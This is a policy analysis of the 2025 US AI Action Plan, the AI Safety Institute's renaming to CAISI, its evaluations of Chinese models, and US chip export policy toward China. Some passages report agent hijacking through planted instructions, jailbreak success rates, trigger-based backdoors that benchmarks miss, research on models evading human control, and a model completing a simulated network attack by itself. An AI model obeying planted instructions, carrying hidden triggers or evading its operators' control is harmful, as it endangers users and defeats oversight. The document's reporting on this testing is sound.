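The Plan recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known as the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, test frontier models from China for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. CAISI would publish the results "as appropriate". The recommendation appears in a chapter on free speech, whose stated aim is for AI to reflect the truth and not "social engineering agendas".

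Under a later chapter of the Plan, CAISI would check adversaries' AI used in the American economy for backdoors (hidden ways into a system), other security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence". The same evaluations would compare American and foreign capabilities and track how widely people were adopting foreign systems. A backdoor in software that runs a power grid is a real danger that any government would want to find, but tracking the adoption of a rival's systems is market research. Because CAISI would do both in one programme, this part of the Plan leans towards dominance on the fourth marker, the purpose of safety work.

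#### Chinese influence in international bodies

The AI Action Plan mentions China most prominently in the title of a chapter on countering its influence in international governance bodies. The chapter lists the United Nations, the G7, the G20 and several standards organisations. The plan supports "like-minded nations" working together on AI, but says too many of these bodies' efforts have produced burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. It also objects to Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

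The Plan proposes arguing within these bodies for rules that promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". It does not propose leaving them, and it neither proposes nor rules out talks with Beijing about AI risk. Biden's order had called for promoting safety principles with competitors as well as allies, but the Plan does not. This is evidence of a shift on the fifth marker, joint rules with China, although the Plan's specific complaint about China concerns surveillance cameras, not the testing of dangerous models.

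#### Export controls

The July 2025 AI Action Plan covers export controls in three chapters. It argues that advanced computing power makes new military capabilities possible, and that denying it to adversaries is a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security". To stop smuggling, the Commerce Department and White House offices would explore using location features on advanced chips to confirm that they aren't in a country of concern. Commerce would also work with intelligence officials to find where buyers were diverting chips.

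The main loophole that the AI Action Plan aims to close is in chipmaking equipment. The United States and its allies control the export of the major machines but not many of the component sub-systems, so China can buy parts for machines it can't buy whole. Under the plan, the Commerce Department would write new controls on those parts.

Allies would have to adopt similar controls and not "backfill" by selling China what American companies may not. If they refused, Washington could use tariffs or its foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to some goods made abroad with American technology.

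The AI Action Plan's proposals are tougher than the general promises Lutnick and Vance had made, but they concern enforcement, equipment and allies. None of its recommended actions sets out which AI chips American companies may sell to China, the decision with the most money at stake. Later chip licences can still be judged against the plan's language about denying computing power to adversaries.

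#### Exporting the American AI stack

The other half of the trade policy is to sell as much as possible to everyone else. The Commerce Department would gather proposals from groups of companies for complete export packages of chips, models, software and applications, and other agencies would help close the deals. The offer is open to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", if they meet American security requirements. The AI Action Plan warns that failing to meet these countries' demand would be an "unforced error" that would send customers to America's rivals.

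A government that fears depending on China for AI may be almost as reluctant to depend on the United States. Cameron Kerry, in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, thinks the Plan will strengthen the movement for "sovereign AI", in which countries try to benefit from AI while keeping control of it.

The Plan's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, including Chinese companies, is also hard to reconcile with its aim of stopping adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation". The Plan's answer seems to be that open models could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value", but it does not discuss what adversaries would gain from them.

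The Plan's remaining, shorter passages on adversaries call for agencies to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, compare how quickly American and foreign armed forces are adopting AI, and keep adversaries' technology out of data centres and the networks that serve them. The Plan also says that adversaries have raced ahead in collecting scientific data. On the second marker, China's role, the Plan treats China throughout as a rival to outbuild and restrict, and nowhere as a partner in reducing risk or a customer to keep on American technology.

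### The safety work that remained

The Plan contains more safety work than its title, *Winning the Race*, suggests. Its introduction sets the goals of preventing misuse and theft of AI and monitoring "emerging and unforeseen risks". The Plan gives different reasons for different parts of this work, and those reasons matter more here than the amount of work.

#### Interpretability, control and robustness

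In its chapter on safety research, the AI Action Plan acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood". Engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. The plan therefore calls for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to run a programme on interpretability (working out why a model does what it does), control (keeping it within set limits) and robustness (making it resist inputs designed to trick it). It also proposes an event where academics would test AI systems for weaknesses.

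The reason they give is mostly military. Unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, and breakthroughs would let the United States use AI more fully for national security. This is close to Sullivan's argument that safety work speeds adoption, with the armed forces as the main user. The purpose probably doesn't affect the research much, because a method for explaining a military model's behaviour ought to work on a civilian one.

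Researchers who work on AI control usually worry about models that deceive their operators or resist correction. The AI Action Plan calls for research on control and acknowledges that models are unpredictable, but unlike Biden's order, it never mentions a model evading human control.

#### Testing for cyber and weapons risks

CAISI would lead tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The stated purpose is national defence and homeland security. The AI Action Plan adds that because American models are the most capable, foreign adversaries will probably soon have models with the same dangers.

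The argument is clever because it gives a government preoccupied with China a reason to test American models even if it trusts the companies that make them. Its weakness is that a government testing to forecast what its rivals will have doesn't need to do anything about the American models it tests, and the Plan doesn't recommend what to do if one turns out to be dangerous. Biden's order didn't let the government block a release either, but it did require companies to describe the steps they had taken to reduce the risks.

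#### Biosecurity

The Plan's strictest safety measure would require every institution that receives federal money for scientific research to use suppliers of synthetic DNA and similar molecules that screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who their customers are. The Plan calls for enforcing this requirement rather than relying on "voluntary attestation", and for suppliers to share data on suspicious customers.

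The screening is meant to stop malicious people from using AI to help make pathogens. The AI Action Plan does not mention a race in this chapter, and it calls for allies and partners to adopt the same screening.

#### Incident response

The AI Action Plan also calls for the government to prepare for AI system failures. CAISI and its parent agency would work with industry to give cyberattack response teams standards and tools for AI incidents. The federal cybersecurity agency would revise its response guides to cover AI, and a new centre would help operators of critical infrastructure share warnings about AI security threats.

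The measures are meant to limit damage to critical services, a safety goal that does not involve competing with a rival. They are all domestic, and the AI Action Plan does not suggest warning other governments about an incident.

#### Distrust as an obstacle

In its chapter on adoption, the AI Action Plan attributes the slow spread of AI in fields such as health care partly to distrust and a lack of clear standards for reducing risk. On this point the Plan is closer to Sullivan and von der Leyen than to Vance's Paris speech five months earlier, which treated safety mainly as something that slowed AI developers down.

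### Did the Plan abandon safety?

The table compares the Plan with the order that Trump revoked.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | AI Action Plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Safe and secure AI, with US leadership through responsible innovation | Global dominance |
| Risks named | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control, discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy | Weapons, cyberattacks, theft, foreign backdoors, system failures, deepfakes, ideological bias |
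| Role of China | Probably among the "competitors" with whom to promote safety principles | Rival to outbuild, restrict and counter in international bodies |
| Duties on developers | Report training plans, security measures and test results for the largest models | No general duty; tests in partnership with companies; political neutrality for sellers to the government |

Some critics thought the administration had given up on safety. One group quoted by Good Morning America (2025) accused it of putting profits over public safety and letting companies "release untested products". IAPP's analysts were more measured, but also found no guardrails and only "slight nods" toward them. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, a post by the advocacy group ARI, is more favorable. It identifies six areas in which the Plan would increase oversight or reduce risk, and treats the research on interpretability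 and control as central.

Under the Plan, federal officials would still test frontier models for the weapons and cyber risks listed in Biden's order, and they would fund research into how models work. The charge that the administration abandoned safety is therefore wrong about the government's own work, but it is much stronger about companies. Biden made reporting compulsory, whereas the Plan has CAISI work with developers "in partnership", so a company that declined to cooperate would face no penalty.

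The rival description, that the White House recast safety as national security, fits the AI Action Plan's military case for interpretability research and its idea of testing American models to forecast foreign ones. But it overstates how new this was, because Biden's order had already listed biotechnology, cybersecurity and "other national security dangers" as the most pressing risks. It also leaves out the chapters on biosecurity and incident response, where the Action Plan treats preventing harm as a goal in itself.

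The larger change is that safety became narrower and more voluntary. The AI Action Plan does not treat discrimination as a risk, although Biden's order devoted a whole principle to it. The Plan even calls for deleting references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from the government's guide to managing AI risk. It also does not mention evasion of human control, at least by name, which breaks with Biden's policy and matches Vance's silence on the subject in Paris. The purpose of safety work changed less, because the Plan still aims to prevent some harms whether or not doing so helps America to win.

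### Trump's speech and the three orders

The White House launched the Plan on 23 July at a Washington event called "Winning the AI Race". One of the hosts was the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. In a statement for the day, released by the White House (2025), Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable" and looked forward to a world that "continues to run on American technology". The second phrase describes dominance as market share, as the Plan's chapter on exports does.

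The Plan avoided copyright, but Trump raised it in his speech. He argued that nobody could run a successful AI programme if developers had to pay for every article or book that a model learned from. "China's not doing it", he added, according to *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* by Ohlhausen, Ferris and colleagues. How to divide money between writers and AI companies is a domestic question with several defensible answers, and Trump used China to argue for one of them. Thousands of people had asked for the opposite in the public consultation.

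Trump also signed three executive orders that day. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) summarises them:

- *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality first.
- *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* speeds up the construction of AI data centres.
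- *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* creates a programme to promote American AI abroad.

The subjects Trump chose for his orders are better evidence of his priorities than the Plan's wording. The orders bind federal agencies, while the Plan, as IAPP points out, has no force of law. Trump could have made any of its roughly 90 recommendations binding that day, and he chose political neutrality, data centres and exports. None of the orders covers interpretability research, weapons testing, biosecurity or incident response. This suggests that he cared less about that work, but it doesn't prove that he opposed it, because agencies could still do it under their existing powers. He also gave no order on export controls, so the Plan's toughest proposals on China remained advice.

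The Plan can't show what officials went on to do. Many of its recommendations ask agencies only to "explore", "consider" or "encourage", and it gives them no new money. The Plan relies heavily on the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had recently lost staff and funding, according to IAPP. Officials could praise safety testing and still leave the testers short of staff, or promise to deny adversaries computing power and then approve its sale.

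### China's plan, three days later

China published its own *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) on 26 July, at the World AI Conference. The 13-point plan presents AI as an "international public good" and calls for global solidarity, with the United Nations as the main channel for making rules. On the same day, the Chinese government proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* calls the American and Chinese texts "dueling" plans.

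China's plan fits the safety framing in tone and the American AI Action Plan fits the dominance framing, but they differ less in detail. China's plan calls for risk assessments, a system for testing AI, better interpretability, and shared information and emergency responses when something goes wrong. The AI Action Plan calls for most of these too, but within the United States. It is also more specific about the dangers. It names biological weapons and cyberattacks and specifies which agencies should test for them, while China's plan refers to "misuse and abuse" and does not assign the work to any particular body.

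China's text also served Chinese interests. China wanted countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", presumably including the American chip controls. It offered developing countries help with infrastructure, joint laboratories and data, courting some of the same governments that Washington hoped would adopt the American AI stack. It also preferred to work through the United Nations, as its delegates had requested in Geneva in 2024, whereas the United States complained that such bodies produce burdensome rules and give Chinese companies too much influence.

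## From AI Safety Institute to Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The AI Action Plan gave much of the government's model testing to CAISI. In the six months before, the office had lost its first director, and Lutnick had removed "safety" from its name.

### The months before the renaming

Elizabeth Kelly left AISI in early February 2025. Later that month, news outlets reported that NIST, AISI's parent agency, was preparing to dismiss probationary employees. AISI was little more than a year old and had many recent recruits, so such a cut would have hit it hard. It is unclear how many of its testers actually left. IAPP said that NIST had lost staff and funding, but it was referring to the whole agency.

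In March, Wired reported that NIST had changed the agreement that outside researchers sign to work with the institute. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and now asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", for the sake of human flourishing and economic competitiveness. The new phrases come almost straight from Trump's January order, so NIST officials were probably bringing their paperwork into line with it. The change shows which words had become unwelcome, but it is weaker evidence about the institute's tests, because a researcher can check whether a model helps with a cyberattack without calling the work "safety".

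Lutnick still spoke of safety at an awards ceremony on 27 May. He described the need for somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" and promised not to regulate AI, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Two days later, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the planned new name, citing two sources. One had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before, including work with other countries. Axios also noted that AISI had played no part in the Paris summit in February.

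If those sources were right, someone dropped "safety" from the name in the last few days before the announcement. Officials may have disagreed about the word or changed their minds. Either way, the final name looks less like a long-settled plan than it did when Lutnick announced it.

### Lutnick's statement of 3 June 2025

Lutnick complained in his announcement that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint hardly fits AISI, which had never regulated anyone and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements. In his next sentence, Lutnick promised that CAISI would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School the next day, called this language "somewhat contradictory".

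The list of duties in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) is more useful than the quotation. The table compares those duties with AISI's earlier work.

| Work | AISI | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreements with AI developers | Yes | Kept |
| Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Yes | Kept, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
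| Voluntary guidelines and standards | Yes | Kept, mainly for security |
| Tests for malicious actions that a model takes on its own | Yes, under Biden's 2024 memorandum | Dropped as a named risk for American models |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | Yes | Dropped |
| Assessing adversaries' AI, its adoption and its backdoors | No stated role | Gained |
| Foreign rules on AI | Worked with allies on safety testing | Gained the job of opposing "burdensome and unnecessary" ones |

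Most of the testing survived, at least on paper, but the labelling work did not. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, Kelly had described labelling in March 2024 as a focus of the institute, alongside reducing the risks from models. The statement uses the word "security" instead of "safety", except in the office's old name.

The phrase "demonstrable risks" could matter more than the missing word. The Commerce Department had set up AISI partly to study emerging risks, which by definition nobody has fully demonstrated. A strict reading would keep CAISI from working on dangers such as a model evading its operators' control until a model had done so. But the statement introduces its three examples with "such as", so the staff had room to test for other risks. The statement mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in AI systems made by adversaries.

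The duty to oppose foreign regulation is the strangest addition, because it gives a testing office a stake in its own results. If CAISI found that an American model was dangerous, foreign regulators would cite the finding. An office that has to argue against those regulators has a reason to publish less about American models, even if its scientists are honest. The duty is the statement's clearest move towards the dominance framing on the fourth marker, the purpose of safety work.

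### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its first major evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025, as the AI Action Plan had instructed. Its staff compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, some public and some private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

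- **Capability.** The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.
- **Cost.** One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. It was GPT-5-mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).
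- **Hijacking.** AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email, can come across malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to obey them as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.
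- **Jailbreaks.** When testers used a common trick for getting round a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
- **Political narratives.** On a set of politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

NIST also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

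The hijacking and jailbreak results would worry a government focused on either safety or dominance. A model that helps 94% of openly malicious users is dangerous regardless of where it was made, and a company about to connect an agent to its email needs to know how easily strangers can take the agent over. Lutnick used these findings to argue for buying American. They could equally have supported minimum security standards for every model on the American market, but he didn't propose any.

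His claim about dominance depends on which American model is used for the comparison. The table gives percentage scores on eight of the capability benchmarks. CAISI reprinted these scores in December 2025, when it evaluated another Chinese model.

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V3.1 | Best US model | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cyber | 36.7 | 66.7 | 42.2 |
| Cybench | Cyber | 40.0 | 73.5 | 49.5 |
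| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 54.8 | 66.7 | 42.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.0 | 90.2 | 85.5 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 82.2 | 87.7 | 77.7 |
| GPQA | Science | 79.3 | 86.9 | 71.2 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 86.2 | 91.8 | 82.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 77.6 | 91.9 | 72.9 |

DeepSeek's models are open-weight, and gpt-oss was the only open-weight American model in the comparison. V3.1 beat it on six of the eight benchmarks and lost on the two cyber ones. Lutnick described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind", which is fair if the question is who has the best model, at least in cyber tasks. But it's wrong for the large group of companies that want to download a model and run it on their own computers, and the Plan had singled out open models as possible global standards.

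### Later evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI went on testing Chinese models as they appeared.

| Model and company | Results published | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | December 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the best US models |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | July 2026 | About level with GPT-5.2, a US model released six months earlier |
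| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | July 2026 | Well behind the best US models at cyberattacks |

NIST's list of the office's publications also has an entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August 2026.

CAISI (2026) derives the lag in months using a method that examiners use to compare students, treating each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures, then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

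DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as good. If DeepSeek V4 solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should have solved it about 93% of the time. CAISI found that V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which had been the best American model at its release eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 matched American models that were only two months old.

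CAISI's methods give good reason to prefer its estimate to DeepSeek's. The staff committed to their benchmarks before seeing the results, so they could not keep only the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. Two of the nine benchmarks were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. The staff also reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that they were running the model properly.

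The estimate is still sensitive to the choice and weighting of benchmarks. In mathematics, DeepSeek V4 came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three benchmarks, mostly because both models got nearly everything right. The gap came mainly from hacking puzzles (32% against 71%), an abstract reasoning test (46% against 79%) and CAISI's own software test (44% against 78%). CAISI gave five subjects equal weight, and it used only one benchmark to measure V4's abstract reasoning. When it assessed GLM-5.2 in July, it left abstract reasoning out. The fall in the estimate from eight months to six is therefore poor evidence that China was catching up.

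CAISI published some findings that favoured the Chinese companies, which suggests that it did not exist only to discredit Chinese AI. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. This reversed the 2025 finding on cost, which Lutnick's department had included in its headline results. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), though attacks tailored to each model worked better on it than on the closed American models.

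CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that required it to build working attacks on software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

#### Kimi K3 and the choice of rivals

CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, which had also replaced "safety" in its name. They published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known software flaws into attacks. The strongest American models averaged 76%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, while the American models did so on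 about 20 of the flaws.

CAISI did not name those American models. Two weeks earlier, its GLM-5.2 assessment had included ExploitBench scores for two publicly released American models, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The two sets of scores are only roughly comparable, since GLM-5.2 itself scored 21% in the first and 24% in the second. Still, Kimi K3 was apparently much closer to products Americans were already using than to the unnamed leaders. Comparing it with the leaders is a reasonable way to judge whether China has caught up, but someone defending a company's network would also want the comparison with publicly released models.

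*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also contains a worrying result that the headline finding overshadowed. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it a way in. A real attack would be harder, because the simulation had no human defenders and deliberately included a path to the end.

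Moonshot planned to release the model's weights within days. Anyone who downloads the weights can keep them and remove the model's refusals. For safety, the arrival of a free model with this ability mattered at least as much as how far it trailed the leading models. The report covers both but opens with the gap.

#### Safeguards, language and backdoors

To measure capability in the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI switched off the extra filters that American companies put around their models, because a refusal would hide what a model can do. It left those filters on when measuring safeguards, testing the American products as the public would use them. It tested the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers, and acknowledged that testing the Chinese companies' online services might give different results.

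Both choices are defensible, since a criminal who downloads a model won't add a filter to it. But the safeguards comparison is partly between a finished American service and a Chinese model without added filters. That makes it weak evidence of whether Z.ai's engineers care less about misuse than OpenAI's do, and it doesn't measure how safe Z.ai's own online service is.

The results of the political tests depend heavily on the language of the question. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when testers asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An American business using the model in English would see the lower rate, which a single average across languages would hide. The test measures only agreement with Chinese propaganda, so it can't show whether American models favor the US government's version of events.

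CAISI reported no results on political narratives in its assessments of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. The Plan had specifically asked for such tests, so their absence from three assessments in a row suggests that CAISI's technical staff, or their superiors, had come to see cyber ability as more important. That moves the work closer to what AISI was doing in 2024.

The main findings of these evaluations do not include a backdoor either, the danger officials mention most often when they warn companies against using Chinese AI. This is only mildly reassuring, because whoever hides a backdoor can make it respond to one particular phrase or date, and a benchmark without that trigger would miss it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that the security of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

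### Three directors and another new name

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns left the job in under a week, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026). Chris Fall took over in April and resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July without giving a reason, but one of its officials told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary.

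Arvind Raman then became acting director. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, and NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as head of the agency only two weeks before, so he was dividing his time between CAISI and a job he had just started. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but it does not appear to have done so by early December.

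The turnover makes it hard to believe the office was a high priority, however its superiors framed its work. A government that saw testing as vital to winning the race would also want someone in charge of it. But the vacancy did not stop the staff, who released the Kimi K3 results three days after the news of Fall's resignation.

By October the office had changed its name again, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that federal agencies had begun to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI), a term that some experts find more aspirational than accurate. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same duties as in June 2025, almost word for word, with "SI" in place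 of "AI".

### Did the priorities change?

Carvao thought that at least the first renaming was more than a change of words. In July 2025, Carvao called it a pivot between two visions of AI governance, one that stressed long-term risk and public accountability and another that put "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". Carvao argued that the names officials give institutions reflect what they think the institutions are for.

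ARI, the advocacy group that later welcomed the Plan's safety research, took the opposite view. Its announcement, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, describes the change as the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credits support from both parties. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, also understood Lutnick to mean that the office would not abandon safety.

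The publication record supports ARI on how much of the testing continued. NIST lists the output of all three versions of the organization together, and much of the middle period's work would have suited AISI: research on the statistics of model testing, a review of how to monitor AI systems after release, and an agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined. The allied network that AISI helped launch in 2024 also dropped "safety" from its name, but it continued to operate and published advice on measuring AI. In the Kimi K3 tests, CAISI was able to run closed American models with their filters off. It could hardly have done this without the companies' help, so the voluntary cooperation that AISI began had evidently continued.

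The evidence supports Carvao's point about public accountability better than the broader claim that competitiveness came above everything. In late 2024, AISI and its British counterpart published joint results on American models that they had tested before release. CAISI's published evaluations, from DeepSeek in 2025 to Kimi K3 in 2026, all covered Chinese models. They used American models for comparison, sometimes without naming them. The Kimi K3 report names the Chinese model that failed to take control of any target, but not the American models that succeeded on about half of them.

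This selective publication is backwards for the public, because by CAISI's own measurements the models most capable of carrying out cyberattacks were American. The office may have told their developers, and perhaps other agencies, everything it found, but outsiders can't check whether anyone acted on it. The selective publication is also the strongest evidence that the office's priorities changed in 2025, because Lutnick's list of duties did not require it and told CAISI to assess American systems as well as adversaries'.

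The range of risks widened again in late 2026. In October the renamed centre joined the federal cybersecurity agency and the National Security Agency in issuing guidance on serious AI incidents (NSA (2026)). Its ten voluntary practices cover AI agents that go rogue, according to Townsend's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026). A NIST report the next month, based on a workshop with more than 400 participants, covers harm from attackers and from AI systems' "malfunction, or unintended actions" (NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026)). Lutnick's statement had named neither rogue agents nor malfunction as a danger of American models. NIST traced the November report to the AI Action Plan, whose chapter on incident response was broad enough to cover a risk the Plan never named.

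## Chip sales to China and the two meanings of dominance

CAISI could test Chinese models without costing an American company a sale. Export decisions reveal more about what the administration wanted, because refusing a sale cost Nvidia revenue and approving one gave Chinese developers more computing power. Between April 2025 and November 2026, officials blocked one chip, allowed its sale again, approved a much stronger one, and then restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries.

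Officials used the goal of dominance to defend two policies. One was to deny China advanced chips so that it would fall behind. The other was to sell it somewhat weaker chips so that its developers would keep depending on American technology.

### The case for denial

Developers of the biggest models use tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, and they need more to run experiments and serve customers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argues that an advantage in computing power compounds because more chips lead to better products, which bring in revenue for more research. If so, limiting a rival's chip supply early could produce a lead that keeps growing.

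China can't easily make up the shortfall itself. It needs good chips in large numbers, and Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, can't match Nvidia on both quality and quantity, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, applied this argument to Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. He wanted officials to compare the H20 with what Chinese companies could buy at home "at a relevant scale" (quoted in Gadget Review's *Behind Nvidia’s H20 Chip Drama*), and he thought it was far superior by that standard.

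Lutnick had argued for denial at his confirmation hearing, and he did so again in March 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), his department's export-control office, blacklisted 80 companies and other organisations, many of them Chinese. He promised to keep the most advanced technologies from "those who seek to harm Americans", according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said he wanted to keep American technology out of hypersonic missiles and military drones.

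### The case for dependence

By July, Lutnick was arguing nearly the opposite. He told CNBC that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello (2025), in *Lutnick*). Sacks said the same day that America should keep its best chips from China but take market share from Huawei. He called the H20 a "deprecated chip" (Lowe (2025), in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*).

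The fullest version of the argument is in an interview on Dailymotion, apparently with Sacks. The speaker calls himself a China hawk and measures the AI race by global market share. By that measure, America wins if its technology has, say, 80% of the market in five years and loses if Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models do. He reasons that technology platforms win by attracting the most users and developers. He argues that selling China the best chips would help it too much, but selling it nothing would speed up its push for independence.

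The argument for selling Nvidia's chips to China is serious. Programmers who write software for Nvidia's chips will find it expensive to move to Huawei's, and sales that go to Nvidia leave Huawei with less money to develop its next chip. Washington can also threaten later to cut off customers who have come to depend on Nvidia.

But the two policies conflict, because denial requires selling China chips too weak to matter, while dependence requires selling it chips better than anything Huawei can supply. Lutnick acknowledged the second requirement when he said America wanted to stay one step ahead "so they keep buying our chips". As Huawei improves, the United States must offer better chips to keep China dependent, which steadily undermines denial.

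Making China dependent on American chips also requires Beijing to let Chinese companies buy them. Some Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remark about addiction "insulting", and Beijing then told technology companies to halt their H20 orders, according to OODA Loop's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders after U.S. official's*.

### How the chips compare

US rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

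| Chip | TPP | Compared with the H20 | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | 1 | Stopped in April 2025, allowed again that summer |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 5 times | Made in China |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,840 | 6.6 times | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B30A | about 30,000 | 12.5 times | Refused in late 2025 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 60,000 | 25 times | Refused |

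The H20 figure is from MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly 12 12 Chip Wars* (2025), and those for the H200 and Huawei's chip are from *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. The B300, Nvidia's flagship when Trump approved the H200, belongs to a newer generation called Blackwell. Its figure is derived from Nvidia's specifications for calculations with very short, 4-bit numbers, so its advantage is smaller in work that needs longer numbers.

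*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes the B30A as a planned Blackwell chip for China with half the B300's performance at half the price. A buyer could therefore match a B300 by buying two B30As for the same total price, so the lower performance per chip would limit buyers much less than it seems to.

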